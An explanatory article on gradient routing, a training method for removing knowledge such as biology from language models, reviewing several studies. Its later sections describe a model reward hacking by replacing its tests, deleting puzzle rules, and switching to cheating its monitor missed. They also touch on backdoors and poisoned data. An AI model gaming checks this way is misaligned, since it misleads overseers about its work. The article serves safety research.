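For language models, Cloud and colleagues checked the removal by retraining the model on the removed material. They trained a model of 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. They added neurons to some layers and used a mask to route the learning from selected words in those stories to the new neurons. They then deleted these neurons and trained the model on 64 other stories to repair the damage. The model's error on forest stories was 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model. On other stories it was 1.67, compared with 1.59. When retrained on forest stories,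 the model learned them almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on them. Deleting the added neurons had little effect in a control model trained without the mask, so the routing was responsible.

The evidence from their larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, is weaker. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the error on general text more than on virology text. After brief repair training and then retraining on two virology examples, the error was still 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on general text, equivalent to perplexity increases of about 20% and 3%. There was no comparison model that had never learned virology, so it's hard to say how much of the knowledge was removed.

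### A stricter mask

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) apply the mask after computing every gradient normally, setting the gradients of the weights they want to protect to zero. The 2024 experiments instead blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons. As the gradient formulas for fine-tuning showed, a neuron's incoming weights learn through the gradient at its output, but its outgoing weights learn through the gradient in the next layer. Blocking the gradient at the output therefore protects the incoming weights, but a labelled example can still change the outgoing ones. It also stops gradients from reaching lower layers through that neuron, which distorts what those layers learn. Setting the weights' own gradients to zero protects both the incoming and the outgoing weights without disturbing the lower layers.

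They also divide the training data into three groups. Examples confidently labelled as unwanted change only the components set aside. For a sample of the examples confidently labelled as ordinary, they switch those components off while the model makes its prediction, so that it learns to work without them. All other examples train the whole model in the usual way.

The third group matters because labels are never complete. To test this, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

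When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues divide the second Spanish token count by the first and call the result leakage, which is 0.7% here. A data filter that missed the same stories would have a leakage of 100%, since the model would learn from them normally. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

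Masking made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model ended with about the same error on English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training. But when the two models were equally good at English, the masked model had learned less Spanish.

Cloud and colleagues hypothesize that unlabelled examples do so little harm because of an effect they call absorption. In their account, labelled Spanish creates Spanish features in the components set aside. Those features also help predict unlabelled Spanish, so they receive much of the update from it. Shilov and colleagues found some support for this. Without any mask, Spanish text changed the components set aside much more than English text did. But the two languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts, which absorption alone would not predict.

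The unlabelled stories were also a random sample, so they resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss unusual examples, which may share fewer features with the ones it catches.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used labels from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The classifier labeled each article with one main topic, so articles on other subjects could still contain biology.

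The researchers compared masking against two data filters. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, and the broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match each model's error. A high value means the model is bad at the subject, and a negative value means it is better at the subject than the ordinary model.

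| Text | Masking | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models do better on general subjects because they spent the same total computation on the remaining articles.

Masking removed the most biology and preserved far more of the related subjects than the broad filter did. Compared with the narrow filter, it removed more biology but also a good deal more medicine and chemistry. An ordinary model could match the masked model's biology with 1% of its training, and the narrowly filtered model's with 4% or 5%. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering might look practical on these numbers, but argue that more capable models could learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses.

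Deleting components can also artificially inflate the error by making the model give extremely low probabilities to biology words. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting the overall probability of each token before measuring the error. They also checked that the error had risen across biology text generally, not just on a few tokens.

The model was already poor at biology before deletion, at 85% on the table's scale, because only one head and 64 neurons per layer could learn from biology articles. Much of the "removed" knowledge had therefore never entered the model. A looser version that let biology articles change more of the network was at 30% before deletion and 88% after. A developer who wants both a knowledgeable model and a safe one from the same training run has to accept less complete removal.

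### How fast biology came back

Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its error on biology matched that of the ordinary model. For comparison, they included an ordinary model from which they had removed biology with RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
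| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Broad filter | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models are the controls that a retraining test needs, because they had learned little biology in the first place. The masked model recovered no faster than they did. The ordinary model saw about 137 million biology tokens in its original training. The masked model needed two-thirds of that amount to catch up, while the unlearned model needed about a tenth. This is much better evidence of removal than any pruning study of language models provides.

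The masked model might have relearned slowly only because it was worse in general. To test this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general error matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to relearn as the one with the narrow filter. But its error on biology fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

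These models are far too small to test on dangerous skills, and error on Wikipedia articles is only a proxy for such skills. A second run that removed military topics instead of biology gave similar results.

### Larger models and separate modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to five billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a module for each sensitive subject, made up of separate neurons in every layer. In a model of 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, each making up about 0.25% of the training text. A developer can delete any combination of the four modules, so one training run gives 16 possible models. A vetted laboratory could have a version with the virology module while everyone else gets one without it.

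Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as filtering that subject's data out of training, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. In the same test, retraining restored almost all the knowledge that an unlearning method had removed from a finished model. GRAM performed about as well as filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million parameters upwards.

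When the labels were accurate, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, then added a small removable set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once and when the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. With those labels missing, GRAM removed the sensitive subjects better than either filtering or adapters, as in the Spanish experiment. The researchers list label errors that depend on the content as an open question.

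According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of the company's production models uses the method. The tests measured only how well models predict text, not what they can do with the knowledge.

### Compared with leaving the data out

Filtering the training data would be the natural standard if labels were perfect, because a model cannot store a document it never trained on. But the classifiers that choose what to remove make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a filter for hazardous biology caught 98% of the targeted text but discarded over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it discarded was hazardous. That study also found that filtered models resist retraining better than unlearned ones.

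*Gradient routing*, by contrast, lets a developer keep doubtful documents, because the developer can train the whole model on them without a mask. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* makes this argument and adds that developers could monitor when a model uses dangerous knowledge, because they know where it is. Experiments support the argument about labels, at least when labels are missing at random.

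Neither approach stops a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. The earlier study found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect it in theirs. A capable model may also work out what it was never taught. In a forum discussion of GRAM, a reader asked whether the method would remain useful once models can work out the missing knowledge themselves. Roland and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, because larger models still predicted the removed subject better than smaller ones did, even though they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size.

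### Models that are already trained

Routing during the original training doesn't help someone who receives a finished model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution, for behaviour that a model picks up in later training. They freeze the finished model and add two new groups of neurons to each layer. Training on examples that a monitor flags as bad changes only one of these groups, which the developer deletes afterwards.

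The target behaviour is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the code that tested its solution. It could cheat by replacing the test, deleting one of its rules or changing the puzzle. The monitor detected cheating only when the model replaced the test.

When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the rule, on about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. The model cheated on 4.7% of attempts at the start. With routing, it cheated on up to 38% before the unwanted part was cut out and on 1.6% afterwards.

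This result doesn't show that unflagged cheating moved into the deleted neurons, because the model hardly tried it during training. It was already earning full reward from cheating that the monitor flags. In some smaller experiments, unflagged cheating did occur throughout training, and deleting the neurons reduced it too. Even so, Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and they did not see the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported.

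In another experiment, researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When they then prompted the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 test tasks. The original model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained without any of the cheating examples.

Routing beat perfect filtering here because the original model could already cheat, and filtering new data cannot change that. But routing also left that ability in the frozen original weights, so switching off the remaining new neurons would restore the original model and its tendency to cheat. Each method had only one training run.

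All these methods depend on somebody knowing what to label. A backdoor in a purchased model is already in the weights that the buyer would freeze. If a developer trains her own model on poisoned data without recognising it, the poisoned examples are treated as unlabelled or ordinary. In Shilov and colleagues' scheme, the worst case is an example wrongly placed in the confidently ordinary group. The components set aside for removal are switched off while the model trains on that example, so everything learned from it goes into the part the developer keeps.
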